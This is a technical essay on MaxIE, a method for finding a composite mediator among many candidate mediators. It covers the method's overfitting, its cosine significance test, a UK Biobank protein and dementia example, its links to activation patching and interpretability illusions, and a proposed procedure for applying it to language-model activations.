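MaxIE also overfits considerably in the simulations. When the coefficients are identical, φ is zero and the largest possible h(w) equals a·b, which is about 0.8 with these settings. MaxIE's average was 0.80 with 20 mediators and 500 observations, 0.87 with 100 mediators and 1,000 observations, and 1.16 with 500 mediators and 1,000 observations. The higher averages exceed the maximum because MaxIE uses the same data to choose the weights and to measure their effect.

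These four scenarios generate the exposure from the mediators, so they don't test causal recovery. Changing the exposure would leave x the same, so the true indirect effect is zero in every scenario, and every number in the table is an association. The two regressions can't reveal this, because normally distributed data can have the same covariances whichever variable comes first. Clark-Boucher and colleagues draw the exposure first, then the mediators, then the outcome, as a test of causal recovery requires. In a language model, the order is known because the prompt comes before the activations.

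### More coordinates than prompts

If p is at least as large as n, the estimate of Σ has no inverse, so step 4 fails. MaxIE then uses a "dual" calculation, which replaces the p × p matrix Σ with the n × n matrix of dot products between the residual activation vectors of different prompts. This calculation solves for one composite score per prompt instead of one weight per coordinate. MaxIE finds a vector of scores for each path, scales both to unit length and adds them. It converts the sum back into weights by taking the shortest of the many weight vectors that produce those scores. With 500 observations and 1,000 mediators, this took 168 milliseconds.

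The result is a maximum only among weight vectors built from the residual activations. Without that restriction, h(w) has no maximum when p ≥ n, because there are enough coordinates for some weighted sum to reproduce the exposure exactly in the sample. Suppose we add to this sum a tiny multiple of a composite that correlates with the outcome. The shift of the new composite stays close to 1. Its slope is the change in Y per unit of the tiny variation that remains at a given A, so it grows without limit as the multiple shrinks. The size of the "largest" effect therefore depends on a convention about which weights to allow.

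With a language model, writing more prompts usually avoids the problem.

### A test for any mediation

MaxIE finds a composite with a positive effect even in pure noise, so Zihuai He adds a significance test. The null hypothesis is that no composite has an indirect effect, which is true only if a = 0 or b = 0. The cosine of φ can serve as the test statistic because it doesn't depend on the strength of either path. The distribution of the largest h(w) under the null hypothesis depends on the unknown strength of whichever path does exist, so the largest h(w) can't be used.

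If one of the paths doesn't exist, the corresponding estimate (d or b) is noise and points in a random direction in p dimensions. The cosine between a random direction and a fixed one averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√p. The statistic

T = cos φ · √((p − 1)/(1 − cos²φ))

then follows a t distribution with p − 1 degrees of freedom, provided that the errors are normal and n is large compared with p. (The dual form uses n − 2 degrees of freedom.) A large positive T is evidence of concordant mediation and a large negative T is evidence of suppression.

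It is unusual for the degrees of freedom to come from the number of coordinates and not from the number of prompts. In an ordinary test, the standard error shrinks as data accumulate, so any real effect eventually becomes significant. Here, more prompts bring the estimated cosine closer to its true value, but the yardstick is the spread of random directions, which stays at 1/√p. T settles at √(p − 1)/tan φ. If that is below the threshold, no number of prompts will make the test reject reliably. The formula gives these thresholds at the 5% level:

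| Coordinates (p) | Smallest significant value of cos φ | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.997 | 4.5° |
| 20 | 0.433 | 64° |
| 80 | 0.219 | 77° |
| 4,096 | 0.031 | 88° |

In the two-coordinate example, cos φ is 0.5 and T settles at 0.58, far below the test's threshold of 12.7. Half of the concept's effect passes through x, but the test wouldn't detect it even with unlimited prompts. The threshold is much less of an obstacle with thousands of coordinates.

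At exactly 90 degrees, the test has no power for any p. T settles at zero because a·b, the numerator of cos φ, is zero, even though a and b are both nonzero and composites with effects of ½|d| |b| and −½|d| |b| exist. So in practice the test responds to the joint indirect effect, which is not what its stated null hypothesis is about.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Testing High-Dimensional Mediation Effect with Arbitrary Exposure–Mediator Coefficients*, test the hypothesis a·b = 0 directly. They note that a and b can both be nonzero while a·b is zero. Their hypothesis counts this as no mediation, so the test is right not to reject it. They divide an estimate of a·b by its standard error, so more data do help. When a and b are both zero, the standard error can shrink too fast for the test to remain valid, so they add a small term to the estimated variance. Lahiry, Mukherjee and Sur (2026)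 point out in *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Mediation Models* that the method still assumes most entries of b are zero. This assumption is unlikely to hold in the residual stream.

### Comparison with testing each path separately

An alternative is to test the two paths separately and reject the null hypothesis only if both tests reject. For many mediators, Zihuai He uses one F-test of whether x predicts the exposure and another of whether x predicts the outcome after adjusting for the exposure.

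Miles and Chambaz (2021), in *Optimal Tests of the Composite Null Hypothesis Arising in Mediation Analysis*, explain why this approach is weak for a single mediator. If neither path exists, two independent tests at the 5% level both reject only 0.25% of the time. This probability changes smoothly with the effects, so it is also very low when both are small but real. They construct a test that rejects exactly 5% of the time wherever the null hypothesis holds and has more power everywhere else. The test divides the range of each path's test statistic into 40 equally likely intervals and rejects when the two statistics fall into the same interval, ignoring sign. A rejection is awkward to interpret because it can occur when both estimates are close to zero. The cosine test is somewhat similar, because it depends on the agreement between two estimates and not on the strength of either.

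In simulations with 200 observations and a weak signal of 0.20 on both paths, the cosine test detected mediation in 84%, 72% and 45% of datasets with 20, 40 and 80 mediators. Separate testing detected it in 66%, 29% and 3%. The cosine test's false-positive rate stayed near 5% in most settings but fell to 1.3% with 80 mediators when the exposure had no relation to x.

The comparison favors the cosine test because both signals are on the same coordinate, which makes φ zero, the best possible case for that test. Separate testing doesn't benefit from this alignment, and it would perform only slightly worse at 90 degrees, where the cosine test fails.

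The comparison also seems to understate the power of separate testing. When one path is strong and only the other is missing, separate testing should give about 5% false positives, but Zihuai He's version gave 0.3% or less with a strong path to the mediators and b = 0. This is probably because its outcome regression leaves out the exposure, so the exposure's direct effect counts as noise. A rough calculation with the same settings gives a standard version about 20% power at 80 mediators instead of 3%. The cosine test would still have more power there, but by a much smaller margin.

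For language models, the ranking probably reverses, because the cosine test is most useful when observations are scarce, and prompts are seldom scarce. With p fixed and enough prompts, separate tests will detect any nonzero a and b, whatever the angle between them.

### Age, blood proteins and dementia

Zihuai He applied MaxIE to data from 38,383 participants in UK Biobank, with age as the exposure, 2,916 blood proteins as candidate mediators and dementia (1,205 cases, 3.1%) as the outcome. The outcome is binary, so the linear model is an approximation. MaxIE chose its weights on 70% of the participants, and the remaining 30% were the test set.

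The estimated cosine was 0.107, an angle of about 84 degrees, so at a given age, the protein score that best tracks age has almost no correlation with the score that best predicts dementia. The test still rejects the null hypothesis (p-value 6.4 × 10⁻⁹) because random directions in 2,916 dimensions have cosines of only about 0.02.

The comparison methods were a score trained only to predict age and one trained only to predict dementia, both with a penalty on the weights:

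| Composite | h(w), training | h(w), test | Proportion mediated, training | Proportion mediated, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxIE | 0.0142 | 0.0058 | 4.07 | 1.57 |
| Trained on age | 0.0028 | 0.0018 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Trained on dementia | 0.0042 | 0.0031 | 1.19 | 0.84 |

MaxIE still has the largest indirect effect on new participants, but that effect is 59% smaller than in training, even though the training set had about nine people for every protein. A proportion mediated of 4.07 means the composite's indirect effect is about four times the total effect of age, which is possible because a negative direct effect offsets the excess.

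If the cosine comes from the training data, the published figures also imply a joint indirect effect of about 0.0027. In that case |d| |b| = 2 × 0.0142/1.107 = 0.0257, and a·b is 0.107 times that. The result is a little under 80% of the total effect of 0.0035, and it is close to the 0.0028 for the score trained on age, as expected if that score approximates d.

As a practical measure of ageing, the composite does well. Its correlation with age in the test set was 0.90, against 0.94 for the score trained on age. It ranked a random person with dementia above a random person without it 84% of the time, against 79% for the score trained on age and 86% for the one trained on dementia. (The paper's conclusion says that MaxIE beats both on this measure, which its own figures contradict.)

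The causal interpretation is weaker. Zihuai He objects to scores trained on dementia because they can pick up proteins that early disease has altered. MaxIE's composite can pick up these proteins too, because it gives b/|b|, the combination that best predicts dementia at a given age, the same weight as d/|d|.

### Uncertainty about the composite

The drop between training and test data matters because MaxIE has no valid confidence interval for h(w). An ordinary interval assumes that w was fixed in advance, but w was selected using the same data. Zihuai He recommends splitting the sample, and suggests that a bootstrap which repeats the whole procedure might give an interval for the best composite's effect. Splitting is easy with a language model, since one can choose w on one set of prompts and estimate h(w) on another. The second set should use new landmarks and new sentence templates, because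 near-copies of the first set would repeat its chance patterns.

The derivation of the significance test assumes normal errors. Zihuai He leaves open how the test behaves when errors are not normal, or when the numbers of mediators and observations grow in proportion. The method is also limited by its linear model. A version with kernels (functions that allow curved relationships) is only a proposal so far.

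Lahiry and colleagues fill part of the gap by deriving confidence intervals for the joint indirect effect, a·b, when p and n are of similar size, without assuming that most slopes are zero. Their method estimates a on one half of the data and b on the other, using a bias-corrected form of ridge regression. It then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates of a·b, which halves the variance in large samples. However, the formula for the error in the estimated shift is the same for every coordinate, so activations with unequal residual variances would at least need rescaling first. The intervals are also for a·b, not for the larger effect that MaxIE finds.

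Individual weights are harder still to interpret, because a protein can receive a large weight merely by correlating with proteins that matter. Zihuai He therefore advises against treating the largest weights as a list of causal mediators. In the residual stream, such a list would mean little because the coordinates are arbitrary. But MaxIE finds the same composite in any coordinate system, as long as prompts outnumber coordinates.

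## What the maximised indirect effect measures

In the two-coordinate example, the best composite has an indirect effect of 1.5, although the joint indirect effect through both coordinates is only 1. The excess comes from the definition of h(w) rather than from sampling error, since the example uses the exact values of a, b and Σ.

### The maximum and the joint effect

Written out in terms of a, b and Σ, the indirect effects of the concordant and suppression composites are

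max h = ½(√(a·Σ⁻¹a) √(b·Σb) + a·b)

min h = ½(a·b − √(a·Σ⁻¹a) √(b·Σb))

The maximum and minimum add up to a·b, the joint indirect effect, so the maximum exceeds the joint effect by exactly as much as the minimum falls below zero. The maximum equals the joint effect only if a is a positive multiple of Σb, the vector that describes how the activations vary with the outcome among prompts with the same A. The concept would then have to move the activations in the same pattern in which they vary with the outcome for other reasons, which is very unlikely with thousands of coordinates.

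The first square root, √(a·Σ⁻¹a), is the gap, in standard deviations, between prompts with and without the concept along the direction that best separates them. The second, √(b·Σb), is the standard deviation of b·x among prompts with the same A, so it measures how much the activations move the output for reasons other than the concept. Neither square root depends on whether the concept affects the output.

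Suppose a probe misclassifies one prompt in a thousand. If the spread is normal and the two groups are equally common, the gap is about six standard deviations. Suppose also that variation in the activations unrelated to the concept gives the logit difference a standard deviation of 2. Even if a·b is zero, the best composite then has an indirect effect of ½ × 6 × 2 = 6 logits, and the suppression composite has one of −6.

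The choice of prompts can also change the maximum without changing the joint effect. In the table below, only the variation across prompts differs. As before, a = (1, 2) and b = (1, 0), so the joint effect is always 1.

| Residual variances | Covariance | Largest h(w) | Smallest h(w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 1.62 | −0.62 |
| 2 and 2 | −1 | 2.03 | −1.03 |
| 1 and 5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

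The last row shows the special case with no excess, in which whatever moves the first coordinate moves the second twice as far on average, as the concept does.

The joint effect is also easier to estimate, because least squares estimates a·b without bias in the linear model. In Zihuai He's simulations with identical coefficients, MaxIE's average rose well above the true maximum, while the weights that best predict the exposure gave steady averages of 0.78, 0.82 and 0.80 with 20, 100 and 500 mediators.

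For the blood proteins, the maximum indirect effect is much larger than the joint one. In the training data, MaxIE's composite mediates 4.07 times the total effect of age, while all the proteins together mediate about 0.79 times that effect. The second figure assumes that the published cosine of 0.107 between d and b comes from the same data, which other figures from Zihuai He make very likely. The MaxIE and MaxCor composites both lie in the plane of d and b, so their training-set correlations with age and dementia determine the angle between d and b. These correlations give a cosine of about 0.109.

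The suppression composite's proportion is then 0.79 − 4.07, or about −3.3. MaxIE's composite accounts for four times the association between age and dementia only because it leaves out the suppression composite, which cancels most of its effect.

### The part of the shift that a composite keeps

Rearranging the formula for h(w) gives another way to see the excess:

h(w) = b·(Pa), where P = Σww′/(w·Σw)

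Here w′ is w written as a row, so ww′ is a matrix. Multiplying the shift a by P gives the vector along Σw that would change the composite by the same amount as a. Applying P twice gives the same result as applying it once, so P is a projector. In the linear model, h(w) is how much the output would change if the concept moved the activations by Pa instead of a. The remainder, a − Pa, has no effect on the composite because w·(a − Pa) = 0.

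For w = (1, 1) in the example, Pa = 3 × (3, 3)/6 = (1.5, 1.5), and the remainder is (−0.5, 0.5). Only the first coordinate affects the output. Pa, the part that the composite keeps, moves that coordinate by 1.5, which is more than the concept's full shift of 1. The remainder moves it back by 0.5.

The remainder, (−0.5, 0.5), is also the part that the suppression composite keeps. This holds in general for the pair that MaxIE returns. The two composites are uncorrelated among prompts with the same A, and the parts they keep add up to a, so their effects add up to a·b. But switching the concept on produces both parts at once, so on average it never moves the activations by (1.5, 1.5) alone.

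Two other composites have an indirect effect of a·b. The composite d·x keeps the entire shift, since Pa = a when w = d. The composite b·x discards only the part of the shift that has no effect on the output. As w turns from d to b, h(w) rises from a·b to its maximum halfway and then falls back to a·b.

Zihuai He presents this rise as MaxIE's advantage over scores trained on one path, and notes that the rise is large when the two paths are nearly at right angles. But when they are exactly at right angles, the joint effect is zero, so the whole rise is excess.

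### Reading and writing directions

The projector P measures the shift with w, the composite's reading direction, and reconstructs it with Σw, the composite's writing direction.

Neuroscientists face the same distinction when they interpret classifiers of brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call a reading direction an extraction filter and a writing direction an activation pattern. A filter must pick up the signal and cancel the noise, so it can put a large weight on a measurement channel that contains only noise. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

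One of their examples has two channels. The experimental condition changes the average of the first channel by 3 and leaves the second alone. The residuals have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The optimal linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second. In the notation used here, a = (3, 0), the classifier's weights are proportional to d = Σ⁻¹a, and multiplying them by Σ recovers the direction of a.

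Haufe and colleagues prove that the activation pattern of a single composite is proportional to the composite's covariance with each channel. They use the total covariance, which includes the variation that the condition causes, while h(w) uses the residual covariance Σ. For w = d, both give the direction of a. For other weights, their pattern is closer in direction to a. In the two-coordinate example with w = (1, 1) and the concept present in half the prompts, a one-unit increase in M corresponds to (0.45, 0.55) by their formula and (0.5, 0.5) by h(w). Using their pattern would therefore give the composite an effect of 1.36 instead of 1.5.

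For MaxIE's composite, the writing direction is

Σw = a/|d| + Σb/|b|

The first term is the shift in activations due to the concept. The second is how the activations vary with the output at a fixed A, which may be unrelated to the concept.

Suppose one coordinate of x records whether the landmark is in Paris, but later layers don't use it because they get the city from another position. A second coordinate records whether the prompt contains French words, which raise the logit for "Paris". Paris and Rome prompts contain French words equally often. Then a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and, if both coordinates vary independently with variance 1, Σ is the identity matrix I. The joint indirect effect is zero, but MaxIE returns w = (1, 1), with an indirect effect of ½. This composite separates Paris prompts from Rome prompts through its first coordinate and predicts the output through its second. Intervening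 to raise the composite would move the logit difference in the expected direction, but only because it would also raise the coordinate for French words.

When Σ = I, the reading and writing directions coincide, and h(w) describes one-direction patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, define this operation for a vector v of length 1. If x₀ is the activation vector in the run to be changed and x₁ the one in the other run, the patched vector is

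x₀ + (v·x₁ − v·x₀)v

If the two vectors differ by a, the patch changes the activations by (v·a)v and the output by (v·a)(v·b), which equals h(v) when Σ = I.

With any other Σ, the two quantities can differ, as they do for the second coordinate in the two-coordinate example. They are guaranteed to agree only if Σw points along w, which happens when w is a principal component of the residuals. To make the change that h(w) describes, a researcher would have to replace the final v in the patching formula with Σw/(w·Σw) and use w for the two measurements.

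### What it means to set a composite

Pearl's definition of the indirect effect depends on what would happen if the mediator took a different value. This is ambiguous for a composite mediator w·x, because many activation vectors x give the same value of w·x.

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate the problem with total cholesterol, which in their example is the sum of HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. Each is either high or low, and total cholesterol is medium when one is high and the other is low. Setting total cholesterol to medium gives a 10% probability of heart disease if HDL is the high one, and 80% if LDL is. A randomised trial of a single drug would produce one answer, and would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could give a very different one.

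With the frequencies in the example, an observational study would show that 61% of people with medium total cholesterol have heart disease. This figure is an average over the ways people happen to reach that level, and it differs from the result of either intervention.

The regression slope of Y on a composite is an average of the same kind. To raise M by one unit, a researcher can add any vector r for which w·r = 1, and the output then changes by b·r. For w = (1, 1) and b = (1, 0), these are some of the possibilities:

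| Vector added to x | Change in M | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| (½, ½) | 1 | ½ |
| (⅓, ⅔) | 1 | ⅓ |

The fourth row is the average change across prompts, Σw/(w·Σw), so it reproduces the regression slope. The last row is the concept's own shift, scaled down to raise M by 1. The concept raises M by 3, so under this convention the composite's indirect effect is 3 × ⅓ = 1, which is the joint effect. If M changes in the way the concept changes it, the indirect effect is a·b for any composite that the concept moves, whatever the weights. The differences in h(w) among these composites therefore come entirely from the convention that M changes along Σw.

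Spirtes and Scheines call an effect determinate if every way of setting the variable to a given value gives the same result. In a second version of their example, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so a medium level gives a 30% probability of heart disease however that level comes about. But another disease in the example depends on HDL alone, so the effect of total cholesterol on that disease remains indeterminate.

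In the linear model, a composite has a determinate effect on Y only if w is a multiple of b. Such a composite always exists if b isn't zero, and its indirect effect is a·b. Its effect is determinate only for the chosen output. For example, if Y is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", two interventions that change b·x equally will have the same effect on Y, but they may have different effects on the logit for "London".

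This limits the causal interpretation of MaxIE. Zihuai He states that h(w) equals the natural indirect effect of the composite under the paper's assumptions. One assumption is that the error in the regression of Y on A and M is independent of all the candidate mediators, not only of M. This requires Y to depend on x only through w·x. The weights w must then be a multiple of b, which makes h(w) equal to a·b. MaxIE's composite meets this condition only when φ is zero, which is also the only case without an excess. When φ is not zero, the maximum is the effect of changing M in one particular way.

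### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues built a small linear network to show how one-direction patching can mislead, and report the same problem in GPT-2. The network multiplies its input by (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden values, then multiplies those by (0, 2, 1) and adds up the results. An input of 5 gives hidden values of (5, 0, 5) and an output of 0 × 5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 5 = 5, so the network copies its input. The three units have different roles:

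- The first unit varies with the input, but the output ignores it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected.
- The second unit is always 0, but it would change the output if something set it to another value. They call such a direction dormant.
- The third unit carries the input to the output.

Raising the input by 1 shifts the hidden values by a = (1, 0, 1), and the slope vector is b = (0, 2, 1). The joint indirect effect is a·b = 1, which is also the total effect. The hidden values are exact multiples of the input, so no residual variation is left from which to estimate Σ. Setting Σ = I makes h(v) the effect of one-direction patching:

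| Direction v | v·a | v·b | h(v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit, (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second unit, (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the first two, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Best direction, (0.44, 0.55, 0.71) | 1.15 | 1.81 | 2.08 |
| Worst direction, (0.60, −0.76, 0.22) | 0.83 | −1.31 | −1.08 |

Patching either of the first two units alone doesn't change the output, but patching along their sum has the same effect as patching the third unit. If the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch activates the dormant second unit because the disconnected first unit differs between the two runs, while the third unit keeps its old value.

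Patching along the best direction with the same two inputs produces an output of about 9.3, although the run that supplied the patch gave only 5. Maximisation therefore finds a mixture of all three units, rather than the third unit alone or the misleading sum. An indirect effect larger than the total effect is a warning sign here because the network has no other route that could offset it.

Requiring the patch to reproduce the total effect exactly wouldn't identify the right direction either, because infinitely many directions have an effect of 1, including the third unit and the sum.

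Makelov and colleagues prove that the strongest combination of a disconnected and a dormant direction gives them equal weight. They write v as cos α times the disconnected direction plus sin α times the dormant one. Patching along v then changes the activations along the dormant direction in proportion to cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. This is MaxIE's bisector when φ is 90 degrees, because the disconnected direction contains only shift and the dormant direction only slope.

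In that case, the largest effect is half the shift times the slope. In the network, this is ½ × 1 × 2 = 1, which matches the true effect only because Makelov and colleagues gave the dormant unit a weight of 2. With a weight of 10, patching along the sum would have an effect of 5, even though the network would still copy its input.

A dormant direction affects MaxIE less than it affects a search by patching. Suppose the disconnected and dormant coordinates are uncorrelated and have residual standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The largest h(w) from those two coordinates is then half the product of the shift, the slope and σ₂/σ₁. A dormant coordinate hardly varies across prompts, so σ₂ is small and the coordinate adds almost nothing to the maximum. MaxIE is more vulnerable to coordinates that vary and affect the output but don't respond to the concept, like the one for French words. A disconnected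 coordinate can also inflate the maximum greatly if it tracks the concept with very little noise, because σ₁ is then small.

### Cancelling mediators and rotated coordinates

Makelov and colleagues point out that the sum and difference of a disconnected and a dormant direction can also count as two mediators with opposite effects. For the first two units of the network, these effects are 1 and −1. They normally cancel, but patching along only one of the directions separates them.

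Makelov and colleagues consider this description less plausible for real networks, because strong features that cancel almost exactly should be rare. By their argument, the description would also require such a pair in nearly any MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature, even if the layer played no part in the task.

The concordant and suppression composites generalise this pair to any angle. MaxIE returns a positive and a negative composite whenever d and b aren't parallel, so the existence of the pair is not evidence for two mechanisms. The proportions of 4.07 and −3.3 for the blood proteins may or may not describe two very large, opposed routes from age to dementia.

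The labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of coordinates, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose we replace the three hidden units with the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3. The network still copies its input, but a becomes (0.71, −1.22, 0) and b becomes (1.41, 0, 1.73). The misleading sum is now the first unit and carries the entire effect, 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. The second unit is disconnected and the third is dormant. The original third unit, which seemed to be the true mediator, is now a combination of these two units. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rework the same network and reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

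The joint effect of 1 and the extremes of 2.08 and −1.08 are the same in both sets of coordinates, so we can't use them to tell which direction is the real mediator. Makelov and colleagues reply that in their real examples, a rotation that swapped the labels would have to mix activations from components with different functions, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. That argument doesn't apply within a single residual-stream vector, because its coordinates are arbitrary.

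## Estimating the two paths in a language model

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied a composite mediator to a language model's activations. The method needs only the shift vector a, the slope vector b and the residual covariance Σ, which are all easy to get from a model. A researcher can measure b by changing the activations directly, which isn't possible in studies of people. The procedure below follows from the linear model of the previous sections, and its worked examples use invented numbers.

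### The procedure

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. Choose the two next tokens whose logits define the outcome Y.
2. Choose a layer and a token position. The residual vector there is x.
3. Divide the pairs into an estimation set and a test set with no landmarks or sentence templates in common.
4. Run the estimation prompts and record x and Y. The average x with the concept minus the average x without it estimates a.
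5. Estimate b by regression, from gradients or from random perturbations.
6. Subtract each group's average from its activation vectors and compute the covariance matrix of what remains. This estimates Σ. Add a small constant to its diagonal.
7. Solve Σd = a. Compute |d|, |b| and cos φ, then the two composites, d/|d| + b/|b| and d/|d| − b/|b|.
8. On the test set, measure each composite's shift and slope with the weights unchanged. Report their product together with cos φ, the joint effect a·b and the total effect.

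The last step includes the joint effect because, as the previous section showed, the best composite's effect can be several times larger.

### Writing the prompts

The Colosseum and the Louvre differ in more than their city. If the Roman landmarks in a set of prompts are older on average, a will also contain whatever the model uses to represent age, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't remove it. We can match the landmarks on age, type and fame, or state the city in the prompt ("The hotel is in Paris", "The hotel is in Rome") and keep everything else the same.

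The contrast within a pair determines what *a* means. *THESIS-MoE* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), compares two designs. Contrastive activation addition, an established method, keeps the user's stated belief in the prompt and compares a forced answer that agrees with that belief to one that doesn't. The resulting vector may partly represent the answer itself. *THESIS-MoE* keeps the answer fixed and compares prompts with and without the stated belief. A composite mediator needs the second design because the exposure has to be a property of the input, and a contrast between answers would mix the outcome into the exposure.

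Closely matched pairs are good for estimating a, but Σ and the regression estimate of b need variation between pairs. That variation has to come before the chosen position, since a token's vector can't depend on later words. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal", which have the same vector at "bar". If x is the vector at the landmark's last token, rewording the text after the landmark adds prompts but no variation in x.

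A large set of prompts can also have little variety. Combining 100 openings with 200 landmarks gives 20,000 prompts, but if each opening and each landmark added a fixed vector to x, the residuals would span fewer than 300 dimensions. In a real model the openings and landmarks also interact, so Σ would probably have an inverse, but most directions would have very little variance. Varied natural text is better than a grid of templates.

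The number of pairs needed to estimate a depends on how much the within-pair differences vary. Let V be the variance of these differences, summed over all coordinates. With m pairs, the cosine between the estimated and the true shift is about 1/√(1 + V/(m|a|²)). If V is ten times |a|², this is 0.71 with 10 pairs, 0.95 with 100 and 0.99 with 500. The estimate converges with fewer pairs when their differences point in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares vectors from small samples with a reference vector from a sample of 500 and shows the same pattern, with faster convergence on datasets where steering worked better. Estimating d takes more pairs than estimating a, because solving Σd = a magnifies errors in directions with little variance.

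### Choosing a layer and position

The final position after the last layer is a useful place to test the code. Apart from layer normalisation, b there is the unembedding vector for "Paris" minus the one for "Rome", and the joint effect a·b should equal the total effect.

Earlier layers are more informative, but the best one to use is hard to know in advance. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts inside models, tries a few token positions at every layer and reports both the best layer's result and the average over layers. Choosing the best of 100 or more combinations of layer and position is another form of selection, so the reported effect should be measured on prompts that weren't used to make the choice.

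Mediation analysis can also guide the choice when the outcome is a whole text rather than a single token. *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues) starts from pairs of texts, one in which steering succeeded and one in which it failed. The outcome is the difference between the probabilities the model gives to the two texts. The method approximates how much intervening on each attention head would change that difference, then steers the heads with the largest effects. In case studies of refusal, sycophancy and writing style, all three versions of the method chose better heads than probes or random selection did. The same outcome could replace the logit difference in a composite mediator analysis, although Y would then be further from a linear function of x.

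### Three estimates of the slope vector

MaxIE uses **regression across prompts**. The researcher regresses Y on x and A, which requires either more prompts than coordinates or a penalty on the coefficients, but no access to the model beyond the recorded activations. The estimate is biased if another part of the network varies with x and also affects Y.

Averaging the gradient of Y over prompts gives b. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes the slope of Y with respect to every coordinate of x in one forward and one backward pass per prompt. A few hundred prompts can be enough, because each one supplies a full vector of slopes, whereas a regression gets a single value of Y from each. The gradient is the rate at which Y changes when one changes x very slightly and leaves the other positions at that layer alone, so correlations across prompts can't enter it.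 Mueller and colleagues describe gradients as technically not causal, partly because they are sensitive to confounding, but that seems too strict for b as defined here. The gradient's main weakness is that it describes only very small changes.

A partial remedy is to use a version of integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the two activation vectors of a pair. With enough points, the average gradient times the difference between the vectors equals the patching effect for that pair.

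*MIB* shows how much the extra points can help. It ranks the connections between model components by their estimated indirect effects, keeps the highest-ranked ones, and measures how far the reduced model's behaviour departs from the full model's. A score of 0 is perfect, and a random ranking scores about 0.7. In one task, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". With Qwen-2.5, single gradients scored 0.15 and integrated gradients with five steps scored 0.02. With GPT-2, both scored 0.03. Surprisingly, exact patching of each connection scored 0.02 with GPT-2 but 0.49 with Qwen-2.5. *MIB* suggests two reasons: patching is slow, so it was run on fewer examples, and effects measured one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many connections together.

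**Random perturbations.** The third option is to add a small random vector r to x, finish the run and record the change in Y. If the coordinates of r are independent with variance τ², the average over runs of r times the change in Y, divided by τ², estimates b. This works without gradients, but each run yields only one number. In the linear model, the cosine between the estimate and the true b after N runs is about 1/√(1 + (p + 1)/N), which is 0.91 for p = 4,096 coordinates and N = 20,000 runs. A least-squares fit does better but still needs at least 4,096 runs.

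The researcher can make the perturbations as large as the differences between real prompts, whereas a gradient can't account for changes that large. If r has covariance Σ, the perturbations also stay mostly in directions in which the activations naturally vary, and the covariance of r with the change in Y directly estimates Σb.

### When the estimates disagree

If the linear model holds, all three methods estimate the same b. By Stein's lemma, regression and the average gradient also agree when Y is a curved function of x, as long as x is normally distributed at a given A and the rest of Y is unrelated to x. A large gap between these two estimates therefore means that the activations are far from normal, that something outside x confounds the regression, or that there are too few prompts.

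A one-coordinate example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that, at a given A, x is 1 in half the prompts and −1 in the other half, and that later layers respond mostly to its sign, so that Y = 4 tanh(10x). Y is then about 4 or −4, and the regression slope is about 4. The average gradient is almost zero because the function is nearly flat at both values of x. Random perturbations with a standard deviation of 1 give a slope of about 1.9 because some of them move x across zero.

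All three estimates are valid, but they measure different things. The regression measures how Y differs between existing prompts, the gradient measures the effect of a tiny push, and the perturbations measure the effect of a push of a given size. If a composite is meant to predict the effects of interventions, b should come from gradients along the line between paired activations, or from perturbations of realistic size. The regression is still worth computing because it gives the quantity that Zihuai He defined, and because a disagreement between it and the other estimates is informative.

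### Regularising the residual covariance

Solving Σd = a divides by the variance in each direction, so when a direction has almost no variance, a small error in a can dominate d. MaxIE's solver adds a small constant λ to each diagonal entry of Σ, which limits this error and has little effect on directions with high variance. Because λ applies equally to all directions, the result doesn't change if the residual stream is rotated, though it does if single coordinates are rescaled.

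If b comes from the regression, the penalty shrinks it too, multiplying the slope along a direction with variance σ² by σ²/(σ² + λ). In the earlier two-coordinate example, λ = 1 reduces the joint effect from 1 to 0.875 but leaves the best composite at (1, 1). One can choose λ by how well the regression predicts Y on prompts held out from estimation. Choosing it by the size of h(w) would favor overfitting unless h(w) is also computed on held-out prompts.

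A more drastic step is to replace Σ with the identity matrix, which removes the need to invert anything. The vector d becomes a, and with b from gradients the best composite is

w = a/|a| + b/|b|

where the lengths are now ordinary lengths. The maximum, ½(|a||b| + a·b), is then the largest effect that one-direction patching can have in the linear model. In the two-coordinate example, w is proportional to (1, 0.62). Patching along it would change the output by 1.62, while its indirect effect with the true Σ is 1.46, slightly below the best possible 1.5.

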